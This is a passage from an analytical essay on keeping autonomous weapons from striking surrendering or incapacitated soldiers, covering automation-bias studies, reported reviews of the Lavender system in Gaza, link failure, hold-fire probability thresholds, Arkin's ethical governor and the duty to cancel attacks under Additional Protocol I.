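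Sparrow adds that a weapon that needs permission for each attack does not "select and engage" targets without an operator, so it is not autonomous under the American definition when used this way. If he is right, mandatory confirmation replaces autonomous attacks on people with non-autonomous ones, rather than making autonomous attacks safer. A state that accepted it for every strike on a person would have accepted most of the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that the ICRC wants.

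That conclusion holds only while the approval step is switched on, and changing a setting may be enough to make the same machine autonomous. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot, used on the border with the North, can reportedly operate without human approval, although Amoroso and Tamburrini found no sign by 2019 that the army had activated this mode. The definition also doesn't depend on how carefully operators check each request. A weapon whose operator approves every request within a second is not autonomous under the definition, and it would probably escape the special review that the Pentagon's directive requires for autonomous weapons, but it would protect a surrendering soldier little better than an autonomous weapon would.

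### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds apiece, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they kept or changed their answer, then chose whether to fire a missile.

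The robot's opinions were random, and it had introduced itself as fallible. Even so, when it disagreed, the 135 participants in the laboratory changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and the 423 online did so in 67.3%. The first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online, but after the robot disagreed, these figures fell to 53.8% and 41.3%. People were less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy", and so to kill, than from "enemy" to "civilian".

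Holbrook and colleagues did not try to replicate real military procedure. Their participants relied on a fading memory of a picture, whereas an operator with live video can look again. The result is therefore more relevant to unclear images, such as a pale smudge on a thermal camera at night, than to a clear view of a man standing in daylight with his arms up.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly correct or incorrect and that the survey described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Overall, they switched their answer 23% of the time, which includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one. When the advice was described as coming from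 an AI, the chance of switching was about 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew most.

Soldiers may resist bad advice better than civilians do. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers modelled only trials with wrong advice, they estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which are more relevant to cases where a machine has missed a surrender.

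The cadets also rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the civilians. A reviewer who did the same would often hold fire needlessly. If the machine correctly flagged a surrender, such a reviewer could overrule it and kill someone. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

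The cadets were students on an international relations course who received a small grade bonus for taking part, and they were not under fire. The test also covered only people who act on bad advice. It did not cover the main danger for a supervisor with a veto, which is failing to act because the machine gives no warning.

In the robot and aircraft experiments, participants gave an answer before they heard the machine's. An operator who confirms a strike normally sees the proposal first and may never form an opinion of their own. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of radiologists that is closer to the operator's situation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct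 ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists were doing a task from their own job, but in a simulation with an unusually high rate of planted errors.

Fatigue and attitudes to AI also bear on who should review attacks. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) gave people guidance on whether faces were real or synthetic. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, people with a positive view of AI may be easier to mislead, which is a problem if they volunteer as reviewers. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired operators became more confident in their false alarms. Exhausted drone crews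 may therefore be more confident when they mistakenly identify a threat.

### The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approval in war comes from journalists citing anonymous sources. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes a source who said that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source said that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. According to Ynetnews, sources also said that the army approved wide use of the system after a sample check put its accuracy at 90%. Ynetnews also quotes an intelligence officer who described constant pressure to supply more targets.

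The army denied the central claim on the day of publication, saying that it does not use AI to designate people as targets (The Washington Times, 2024). In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems to them. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, consider the claim about decisions within seconds probably incorrect. In their view, the errors reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

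Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and the reported reviews concerned suspected membership of an armed group, not surrender. If the source's description is accurate, the reviewers also checked the wrong thing, because confirming that a target is male cannot reveal that the system has listed a male civilian. Similarly, a drone operator has to decide whether an enemy soldier is still fighting, because an operator who checks only whether the person is an enemy soldier will approve an attack on one who is surrendering.

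A longer review does not help much if reviewers use the same flawed information as the machine. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who checks such a tool's output against the tool's own data will usually find that the two agree.

### How many wrongful strikes a reviewer prevents

A human reviewer prevents fewer deaths if they tend to miss the same surrenders as the software. Suppose a drone's software misses 20% of surrenders, so it proposes 20 of every 100 surrendering soldiers as targets. Without review, all 20 would die. A reviewer who misses 30% of surrenders, independently of the software, would reduce the deaths to 6. A reviewer who misses 80% of the surrenders that the software missed would reduce them only to 16.

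| Reviewer | Share of the machine's misses that the reviewer also misses | Surrendering soldiers struck, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 |
| Independent | 30% | 6 |
| As error-prone as the very experienced radiologists | 54.5% | 11 |
| Heavily influenced by the machine | 80% | 16 |

The figure of 80% is plausible, since the inexperienced radiologists misread 80.2% of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. However, their results do not predict how drone crews would perform. Automation bias is also only one reason the software and the reviewer might make the same mistake. Smoke, darkness and a low camera angle can hide a soldier's hands from both, and training the reviewer will not solve that problem.

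An ordinary test of the reviewers could miss the problem. Suppose a reviewer watches footage of all 100 surrenders and misses 30, including 16 of the 20 that the software missed. That reviewer gets the same score as the independent reviewer but prevents four deaths instead of 14. Armies would need to test reviewers on surrenders that the software has already missed.

In use, such cases would also be rare. If 20 of every 1,000 soldiers the drone finds are surrendering, and the software screens out 16 of those, the reviewer sees the other four along with the 980 who are still fighting. That is 245 lawful targets for every unlawful one. Improving the software makes the remaining mistakes rarer, and research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Better software may still reduce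 the total number of surrendering soldiers killed, but part of that gain is lost if reviewers stop checking its targets.

### When the link fails

Confirmation needs a two-way connection, which jammers often cut at the front in Ukraine. It requires less communication than piloting, which takes continuous video and constant steering. A weapon that flies itself could send a short clip of a soldier when it has a signal, then wait for a person to approve or reject the strike. But a clip that takes a minute to arrive shows the soldier as he was a minute ago. Approving the strike before the drone enters a jammed area also means relying on old information, and calling it off later would require a connection too.

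Fibre-optic cable solves part of the problem. Since 2024 Russian and Ukrainian crews have flown many FPV drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them and carry video and commands through it. Radio jammers do not affect it, and the picture usually stays clear near the ground, where hills and buildings block radio signals. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and commonly limits the drone's range to ten or twenty kilometres. It also works poorly for large groups of drones that cross each other's paths. Sparrow's 2015 objection about communications is therefore somewhat weaker for short-range attacks by single drones, but almost as strong for long-range weapons and swarms.

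Designers still have to decide what a weapon does when it has found a person and cannot get an answer from the reviewer. If it proceeds, confirmation protects people only where nobody is jamming the link. Suppose the link fails in 40 of the 100 surrenders in the example above, and the reviewer is the independent one. On average, 3.6 of the 60 soldiers with a working link die. For the other 40, the software alone determines whether the weapon fires, and eight die. The total is 11.6 deaths, compared with 3.6 if the weapon holds fire whenever it gets no answer.

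The military argument for letting a weapon attack without human confirmation is that an enemy who knows the confirmation rule can use a jammer to make the weapon hold fire needlessly. This is a real disadvantage, but an army that uses radio-controlled drones already has it, because jamming stops those drones too. If the weapon holds fire, the army gives up an advantage it hoped to gain but is no worse off than before.

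The default when a weapon loses its link could vary by target. The weapon could keep attacking radars or incoming missiles but hold fire against people. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly propose setting the level of human control by the kind of target and place. The weapon would have to recognise when a vehicle has people in it, and would often get this wrong. Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lost communications were not to select and engage targets that no operator had already selected. They could still strike a target approved before the link failed, so the rule did not protect a soldier who surrendered in the meantime.

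When jamming prevents a person from confirming a strike on people, the case for holding fire is stronger than the case for attacking. Confirmation is required because the software cannot be trusted to recognise surrender on its own, and that is still true when the link is jammed. An exception for troops in immediate danger might be defensible, but a commander should have to invoke it for a particular place and a short time. If it were a standing option in the menu, crews would probably leave it on.

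### Making the second look independent

The simplest way to keep a machine's assessment from swaying the reviewer is to withhold it at first. The reviewer would watch the video and record whether the person is fighting, surrendering, incapacitated or impossible to judge, and a strike would be allowed only if the answer is "fighting". This adds seconds and produces more needless holds, since many lawful targets will be impossible to judge. The approach fits research cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the designs most effective against automation bias make people verify the machine's output for themselves.

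A label such as "no surrender detected" may even do harm. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people may do worse with an automated aid than without it when the aid is less than about 70 to 75% reliable. Software that recognises upright soldiers well but collapsed ones badly could fall below that range for the people who cannot signal. Reviewers should at least know which of these judgements the software is bad at. The cadets at West Point made some use of such information, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training. If an army oversold its software, reviewers would presumably rely on it more.

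Training can expose crews to the rare case more often. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and armies could similarly insert recorded surrenders into exercises. This would also let armies measure how often each crew catches the machine's mistakes. A crew that catches one in five provides only as much protection as the heavily influenced reviewer, even if its manual requires human judgement.

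Human confirmation adds the most protection when a soldier has visibly given up before the drone reports him, the communications link works, and the reviewer has time to look and nothing to lose by refusing. It adds much less when a soldier is lying unconscious in a ditch and neither the camera nor the reviewer can detect that he is incapacitated. Approval also covers only what was on the screen when the reviewer gave it. If the drone is still 40 seconds away, the soldier could raise his hands in that time and still be attacked under the earlier approval.

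## Holding fire when a person's posture or behaviour changes

Under a hold-fire default, the weapon withholds force at signs of surrender or incapacity until the doubt is resolved. This could save a soldier who raises his hands after a reviewer has approved the attack, because the drone's camera still points at him even if nobody is looking at the screen. The default also works under jamming, since it needs no communications link, but it requires software that can detect a change in posture or behaviour.

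The rule has three versions, which differ in what the weapon does after it holds fire. In the first, the drone circles, films the soldier from another angle, and attacks if the signs have gone. In the second, it sends the video to a human, who decides whether to attack. In the third, it leaves the soldier alone unless new evidence shows him fighting.

A design can combine the three, for instance by looking again for five seconds, then asking, then leaving. If doubt remains when the pause ends, the drone has to abandon the attack. A rule that lets it fire by default after ten seconds without a clear answer only delays the attack by ten seconds.

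### Signs that could trigger a hold

Recognising an enemy soldier is easier than telling what he is doing. Sparrow argues that surrender is even harder to recognise, because it consists of intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under enemy control, to signal this, and to make the signal so clear that missing it would be negligent. A camera records only his posture and movement, which usually have more than one explanation.

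| Sign | If he is protected | If he is still a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon dropped | He is giving up, or a wound made him let go | He needs both hands to climb or to throw a grenade |
| Hands raised | He is surrendering | He is waving to comrades or shielding his eyes |
| Lying still | He is unconscious, badly wounded or surrendering face down | He is taking cover, aiming or asleep |
| Leaving cover slowly | He is walking out to surrender, or limping | He is advancing carefully |

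Requiring two signs of surrender at once would reduce false alarms, but it would also exclude people the law protects. The official commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Jasutis and colleagues quote, accepts that a soldier caught by surprise may surrender by raising his arms while still carrying weapons. A detector that required both raised arms and empty hands would miss him.

Speed is also a poor guide to intent. Jasutis and colleagues describe a scenario in which forty soldiers lay down their arms 200 metres away and start walking towards the defenders. At 50 metres, twenty of them begin to run. The runners may be attacking, or they may be fleeing fire from their own side. Jasutis and colleagues conclude that the defenders may attack the runners, but not the others if they clearly still intend to surrender. If an armed drone is overhead, the runners may instead be fleeing the drone.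 Frightened people run even after giving up, as American soldiers did at Malmedy in December 1944 when a German officer opened fire on them while they were surrendering.

The hardest case is a soldier lying motionless on the ground, who may be incapacitated, surrendering or waiting for the drone to leave. Dropping to the ground is a normal reaction to hearing a drone, so the weapon's approach can cause the posture that is supposed to make it hold fire. Jasutis and colleagues also list lying on the ground among the safe ways to surrender.

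Footage of how a motionless person came to be on the ground would help both the software and a human reviewer determine whether he is incapacitated, but the drone may have arrived too late to record it. Watching him for longer may not settle the question either, since a healthy soldier hiding from a drone also has good reason to lie completely still.

### The probability at which to hold

Because the signs are ambiguous, somebody has to decide how much doubt is enough to stop an attack. Let p be the probability that the person in view is protected. Let L be the cost of striking a protected person and M the cost of sparing a lawful target. Striking has an expected cost of pL, and holding fire has an expected cost of (1 - p)M. Striking is the cheaper choice only if

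pL < (1 - p)M, which rearranges to p < M/(L + M).

If L is twenty times M, the threshold is 1/21, so the weapon should hold fire on anyone with more than about a 4.8% chance of being protected. The factor of twenty is only an example. Choosing the factor is a moral and political decision that engineers cannot derive from data.

In a hypothetical case, a weapon using such a threshold finds 1,000 people, 20 of whom are protected. If its detector correctly identifies 80% of the protected people and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, the weapon spares 16 protected people, fails to identify the other 4, and holds fire on 98 lawful targets.

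If L is twenty times M, it is right to hold fire on everyone the detector flags, even though about six in every seven holds are needless. A flagged person has a 14% chance of being protected (16 out of 114), roughly three times the threshold, while an unflagged person has a chance of only 0.45% (4 out of 886). In units of M, the total loss is 20 × 20 = 400 from attacking all 1,000 people and 4 × 20 + 98 = 178 from using the detector. A commander who saw only the share of needless holds might well switch the detector off.

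| L as a multiple of M | Strike only if p is below | Flagged person (14%) | Unflagged person (0.45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Strike | Strike |
| 20 | 4.8% | Hold | Strike |
| 100 | 1.0% | Hold | Strike |
| 250 | 0.4% | Hold | Hold |

If L is less than about six times M, the weapon attacks everyone, whether or not they are flagged. If L is more than about 220 times M, the weapon attacks no one, because this detector cannot provide enough certainty for an attack.

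The result also depends heavily on the share of people in the area who are protected. During a long search that share might level off at 20%, as in the earlier illustration of time limits. Of 1,000 people, 200 would then be protected, and the detector would miss 40 of them. It would correctly leave 720 lawful targets unflagged, so an unflagged person would have a 5.3% chance of being protected. That is above 4.8%, so the weapon should hold fire on everyone, including those who show no sign of giving up. Software that is acceptable over a trench may therefore become unacceptable within an hour, with the same settings, if the defence starts to collapse. The protected share can't be determined from one person's posture, so the commander has to supply an estimate.

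A less obvious drawback of looking again is that the weapon may attack more protected people. Suppose it takes a second look at the 114 people it has flagged and attacks those who now appear to be fighting. If the second look is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, needless holds fall from 98 to about 10, but the weapon also strikes about three of the 16 protected people whom the first look spared. The weighted total of errors falls from 178 to about 154, so the second look scores better under the formula even though it kills more protected people.

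In practice, errors would seldom be independent, because a man in a ditch looks much the same five seconds later, so the second look would clear fewer people of either kind. A safer design would resume the attack only on positive evidence of fighting, such as the man aiming his rifle, and not merely because a sign had disappeared.

### Error rates in footage from drones

The 80% and 10% in the example are invented, and recent research offers little to replace them with. The nearest real figure comes from *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses drone video and body-worn sensors to help army medics judge casualties from a distance. Healthy cadets acted out six behaviours for a small drone. Four counted as injured (an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two as uninjured (crawling and running). The software classified 85.7%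 correctly, so it was wrong about one time in seven.

A weapon would probably do worse, because the cadets wore chest straps that recorded their heart rate, breathing and movement, and enemy soldiers will not transmit such data to an attacking drone. Ahmad and colleagues describe aerial visual evidence alone as "brittle" because of blur, clutter and obstructed views. The cadets were also acting, and the researchers had to simulate the vital signs of some injuries with a model trained on intensive-care records.

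The six categories also differ from the legal ones. A limping soldier can usually still fight. A crawling soldier may be too badly hurt to stand, or may be surrendering, since Jasutis and colleagues list crawling on the knees without a weapon among the safe ways to surrender. The overall accuracy of 85.7% also combines missed casualties with false alarms, which the formula has to treat separately.

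The threshold also requires a reliable probability, and a neural network's confidence score often isn't one. Marcu, Costea and colleagues note in *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure* (2026) that modern networks tend to be overconfident when they are wrong. They tested a reliability check that needs no labelled data. The software predicts how the person will move next, classifies its own prediction, and repeats this ten times. The more often the label stays the same, the more likely it should be correct.

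They also proved a limit on this method, under simplifying assumptions. Let f be the product of two factors: how strongly the classifier favours the correct label over the most similar wrong one, and how strongly the predicted movement favours it. However many times the software gives the same answer, the chance that it is right cannot exceed f/(1 + f). If two behaviours look almost alike, f is close to 1, so the chance of being right is at most about 50% even when every answer agrees. An error rate below 4.8% requires an f above 20. For a wounded man and a healthy one lying in the same grass, f could be far lower. The dataset that Marcu and colleagues recorded contains ten messages, such as "come to me" and "go away", performed indoors by three people. Surrender is not among them.

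Image-recognition software also tends to perform worse in flight than on good still images. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) measured this for a drone that must recognise its authorised operator before it obeys him. The software wrongly rejected the operator 0.32% of the time on selected still images. On the drone's own video, it rejected him 7.3% of the time with the same threshold and 35.1% of the time with the stricter threshold chosen for deployment. These percentages do not apply to surrender detectors, because recognising a person is a different task from reading his posture, but they are a good reason to distrust any surrender detector tested only on clean images.

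In the same study, using one threshold to switch a decision on and another to switch it off reduced wrongful rejections on identical frames from 35.1% to 19.3%. A hold-fire default could work similarly, with a brief but clear view of raised hands starting the hold and only strong evidence over many frames ending it. The weapon would then not fire on the soldier just because his hands disappeared in a single blurred frame.

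### Arkin's argument and the ethical governor

A soldier who waits to see whether someone is surrendering may be shot while waiting. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine can take that risk because its designers need not give it a drive to preserve itself and a commander can sacrifice it. It can therefore follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot first.

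In terms of the formula, Arkin's argument removes part of M. Suppose a soldier regards striking a protected person as only four times as bad as sparing a lawful target, because the target may kill him. His threshold is 20%. If the danger to himself makes up four fifths of M, then M is only a fifth as large for an uncrewed weapon in his place, so L is twenty times M and the threshold falls to 4.8%. The weapon should hold fire in many cases where the soldier's decision to shoot would be understandable, even if he and the people who sent the weapon value the enemy's life equally.

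Arkin also designed a component to put such caution into practice, called an ethical governor after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. In a chapter published by UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, he explains that the governor applies prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and requires an obligation to attack that comes from a human commander. The weapon can fire only if the attack violates no prohibition and the obligation is valid.

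The prototype turned sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone", and checked them against each prohibition. If none applied, it looked for an order that required the attack, and then searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least incidental damage. A failure at any step blocked the strike. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the prototype stopped the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. The design also required a minimum level of certainty about each target, set before the mission. If certainty was too low, the weapon could pause and manoeuvre for a better view.

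The M/(L + M) threshold would fit naturally into this design, but the governor does not solve the problem of recognising surrender. It can block an attack on a man the software has labelled as surrendering, but it will allow the attack if the software mislabels him as a combatant. Arkin's team assumed that accurate identification of targets would eventually be possible. Arkin lists recognising people who are hors de combat among the profound challenges still to be resolved, and he supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. In the UNODA chapter he thought that ethically constrained weapons were probably a decade or two from use in battle, which would be between 2027 and 2037.

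Arkin's argument is strongest for a drone operating far from any friendly soldier. But he wants these systems to work alongside soldiers, in narrow and well-defined situations, where it matters less that the weapon is expendable. If the weapon spares a machine-gunner who is lying still, he may kill the patrol it was sent to protect. If M is half of L, the threshold rises to 33%, and the weapon would attack the flagged people in the example. Even with no friendly soldiers nearby, a man it spares may kill someone the next day, so M never falls to zero.

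Commanders would therefore need to change the threshold as their own troops move, much as Umbrello and Wood propose for the test of who is hors de combat. The higher threshold should apply only to people who could hit those troops in the next few minutes. Otherwise the exception for "friendly forces in the area" would cover most of the front and become the normal setting.

Enemy soldiers would also learn which signs make the weapon stop. Sparrow expects some to feign surrender whenever a drone appears and resume fighting once it has gone. Playing dead is easier, and a soldier who does it only to avoid being hit, not to kill or capture anyone, does not commit the treachery that the Protocol forbids. If half of the 980 lawful targets in the example learned to trigger a hold, the weapon would spare those 490 and, through its ordinary false alarms, 49 of the others. Only 2.9% of the people it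 flagged (16 out of 555) would then be protected people. Under the formula, the weapon should then ignore the flag and strike everyone, including the 16 protected people it would otherwise have spared.

The formula is a bad guide here. A soldier with his hands up does not lose his protection because other soldiers have used the same gesture to deceive. Sparrow accepts that it can be legitimate to attack people who appear to surrender when it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending, but that takes evidence about those people, not just a high rate of deception in the sector. The clearest signs, such as raised and empty hands, should therefore stop the attack whatever the result of the calculation, and the threshold should govern only ambiguous signs, such as lying still. If enemy soldiers exploited the ambiguous signs, it would be annoying for the attacker but tolerable in many places.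 A man who has to lie motionless while a drone circles above him is not firing at anyone, so for as long as the drone can stay, sparing him harms the attacker less than M implies.

### Whether doubt creates a duty to hold

Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat him as one. Article 41 has no equivalent provision for soldiers who may be out of the fight. Jasutis and colleagues put the burden on the surrendering soldier to make his intention clear and unequivocal, and they warn that a soldier who fights until the last moment risks the enemy not noticing his surrender. On this view, a soldier whose gesture is ambiguous remains a lawful target.

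However, the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 support a second look before attacking, because a careful attacker takes one when the delay adds little risk. Five more seconds may be too much to ask of infantry under fire, but a drone can usually wait that long when only the drone is at risk. The best reading is that doubt creates a duty to pause if the attacker can safely do so, though not always a duty to abandon the target. Jasutis and colleagues similarly advise soldiers to stop shooting at enemies who show signs of wanting to surrender, but to keep weapons trained on them and be ready to act.

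That advice also covers groups. If several men shout that they surrender while others in the same trench keep firing, the fight against the others continues. The weapon therefore has to hold fire on specific individuals, which is difficult if its blast would kill everyone within several metres. It may not target the men who have surrendered, though they may lawfully be hurt in the crossfire.

Article 41 requires a clear signal only from people who are surrendering. An unconscious soldier cannot give one, so his protection depends entirely on whether the attacker should have recognised his condition. A weapon that holds fire only for raised hands would therefore leave out one of the three groups that the article protects.

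### How reliable the weapon has to be

Sparrow distinguishes three standards of reliability for machines that have to recognise surrender, and each would put the threshold in a different place.

Under the first, which he calls the "empirical standard of human warfighters", a machine is good enough if it recognises surrender about as well as real soldiers do in the field, including the tired, careless and vengeful ones. Arkin defends this standard for the law of war in general, and Sparrow thinks that anyone who judges the rules of war by their consequences should accept it, since replacing soldiers with slightly better machines would save lives. The standard is hard to apply without knowing how often soldiers fail. In the example, a weapon that missed 4 of the 20 protected people would pass if soldiers missed 6, but fail if they missed 2.

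The "reasonable expectation standard" compares the machine with soldiers who fulfil their moral duty to make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered. Sparrow defends the standard by arguing that an army owes a surrendering soldier no less when it sends a robot than when it sends a person. He associates it with Kantian ethics, in which reducing the total number of deaths cannot override a person's moral claims.

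His most demanding standard is near-perfection. A soldier who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all, and people may fall short of respecting it because their senses and minds are limited. Machine performance has no obvious upper limit, so human performance need not be the benchmark. But a weapon using the detector in the example could approach perfection only by holding fire on all 1,000 people. Supporters of this standard should acknowledge that, until software improves a great deal, it amounts to a ban on autonomous attacks on people.

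Sparrow does not choose between the three standards. The reasonable expectation standard fits Article 41 best, because "should be recognized" also depends on what a careful attacker would have noticed. Combined with Arkin's argument, it sets a higher bar for machines than for soldiers, since a drone can reasonably be expected to wait in many situations where waiting would be suicidal for a person. It also rules out a weapon that performs better than the average soldier but never takes a second look when it easily could. None of the standards limits how often a weapon holds fire needlessly, and a weapon that never fired would satisfy all three, so an army would still have to decide separately how many lawful targets it is willing to spare. A drone can also wait only while it still has room to turn away, and it may not have that room in the last second or two before impact.

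## Checking again before impact and calling off the strike

Re-verification, a fresh check that a target is still lawful, can protect a surrendering soldier only if the operator can also abort the strike after launch. The abort control is useless if the operator has moved on to another screen and does not see the soldier raise his hands.

It is easy to require a way to call off a strike but forget to require a way to check the target again, or the reverse. Boulanin and colleagues place deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the limits on how a weapon is used, but put supervision and intervention under the separate heading of human-machine interaction. An army that asked only for a deactivation mechanism could end up with operators who can switch the weapon off but have no camera feed to show them when they should.

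### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one", that it has special protection, or that the attack can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

This wording fits a surrendering soldier badly. The article is in the part of the Protocol on the civilian population, and "special protection" normally refers to things like hospitals, cultural property and dams. The neighbouring rule on verifying targets also requires planners to check that no other provision of the Protocol, including Article 41, prohibits the attack. The rule on cancelling lacks those words, so a strict reader could say it does not cover soldiers who are hors de combat.

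The gap between Articles 41 and 57 of Additional Protocol I matters little when an operator is watching. Article 41 forbids attacking a man who is surrendering, and an operator who sees his raised hands and lets the drone fly on is attacking him. The gap matters more when nobody is watching, because Article 57 requires the attacker to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, while Article 41 covers only what the attacker should have recognised in the circumstances.

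Under the Protocol, the duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel is not assigned to anyone in particular. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the Law Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, concludes that the duty to cancel applies at every level, and above all to the people carrying out the attack, because they may learn things the planners could not have known. In one of his examples, an aircrew sent to bomb a command centre sees a protective emblem on it. The crew must suspend the attack, report the emblem and ask for confirmation, and the attack stays suspended unless confirmation comes.

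Planners also have a duty to call off a strike. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, aircraft had attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower and steadier aircraft to look, and cancelled all further attacks when it reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner adds that the planners could still be liable for not doubting the target before the first attacks.

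Britain reads the duty more narrowly. In a statement reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, it limits the duty to people with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". This is sensible for an infantryman who has no say over an air strike. But when an autonomous weapon is out of radio contact, the commander has the authority to stop the attack and no practical way to do so. There is no aircrew to stop it either, so the duty binds nobody when a soldier raises his hands, and an army could reduce its obligations by buying weapons that nobody can stop.

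The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a piloted drone was available and would have let someone intervene, the attacker may have had to use it. This argument concerns harm to civilians. Extending it to soldiers requires Article 41, which covers surrenders that the attacker "should" have recognised. An attacker can hardly excuse missing such a surrender by saying that his choice of weapon made it impossible to recognise.

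### What becomes apparent when nobody is watching

On the narrowest reading, a fact becomes apparent only when a person learns it. A drone might film a soldier throwing down his rifle and its software label the gesture correctly, but nobody would have to cancel the strike if no human received the label. This reading would give armies an incentive to keep their operators uninformed.

Quéguiner rejects wilful blindness, using the example of a tank driver who is ordered to destroy a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. In Quéguiner's view, the driver may not assume that his superiors have taken them into account, and must at least pause to let them leave or to have the order confirmed. The ICRC similarly wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

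Sari (2026) goes further in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it at activation, when that target is still unknown. The ICRC, by contrast, wants the user to judge every possible strike in advance. States have not settled the matter. In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) list among the open legal questions how far ahead of a strike people may make the required evaluations.

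Sari describes three ways to meet the duties that arise after a weapon is activated. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, its software can make the assessment, or it can disengage as soon as it detects a possible problem. He is writing about civilian harm, but the options also apply to surrender. Human assessment slows the attack. Software is not yet good enough at judgements that depend on context. Automatic disengagement is the least technically demanding option because the software only has to detect that something is wrong, but it severely limits what the weapon can be used for.

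The most defensible reading is that anything the weapon's sensors and software register counts as information the attacker has, because the software replaces an observer whose report the army would have had to act on. Under this reading, however, a surrender would never become apparent if the weapon had no means of detecting it. Article 41 partly closes this loophole by also protecting people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight.

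### Whether weapons must be stoppable

The ICRC holds that a user can meet the duty to cancel an attack only if designers make it possible. Autonomous weapons must therefore let the user monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate them in time, to the maximum extent feasible. The ICRC accepts a self-destruct mechanism as a fallback, but this mechanism, like the timer in a mine, mainly protects people who come later. It does little for a soldier who surrenders during the attack, unless something detects his surrender and triggers the mechanism.

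The opposing case starts from the fact that nobody can call back a bullet, a shell or an unguided bomb, and no treaty bans them for that reason. *Out of the Loop* (2013), an article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that defends the legality of autonomous weapons, accepts that the precautions in Article 57, including the duty to cancel an attack, apply to them in full. But it holds both humans and machines to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection. On that view, a commander who acted reasonably at launch has not broken the law merely because the weapon could not be stopped four seconds before impact.

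Quéguiner argues that states have no duty to buy the most accurate weapons on the market, even if they can afford them, but must use the ones they own when this is practically possible and would spare civilians. By analogy, this suggests that a state need not buy weapons that can be stopped after launch, but that a commander who has them should choose them over other weapons where people may surrender.

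The middle position is probably right as a description of current law, but the comparison with shells is a weak argument about what the law should be. A gunner chooses what to fire at and then fires, while an autonomous weapon may fly for an hour before it has a target. Being able to abort matters more when more time passes between the last human judgement and the impact, and it hardly matters for a bullet that arrives within a second.

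### The time budget

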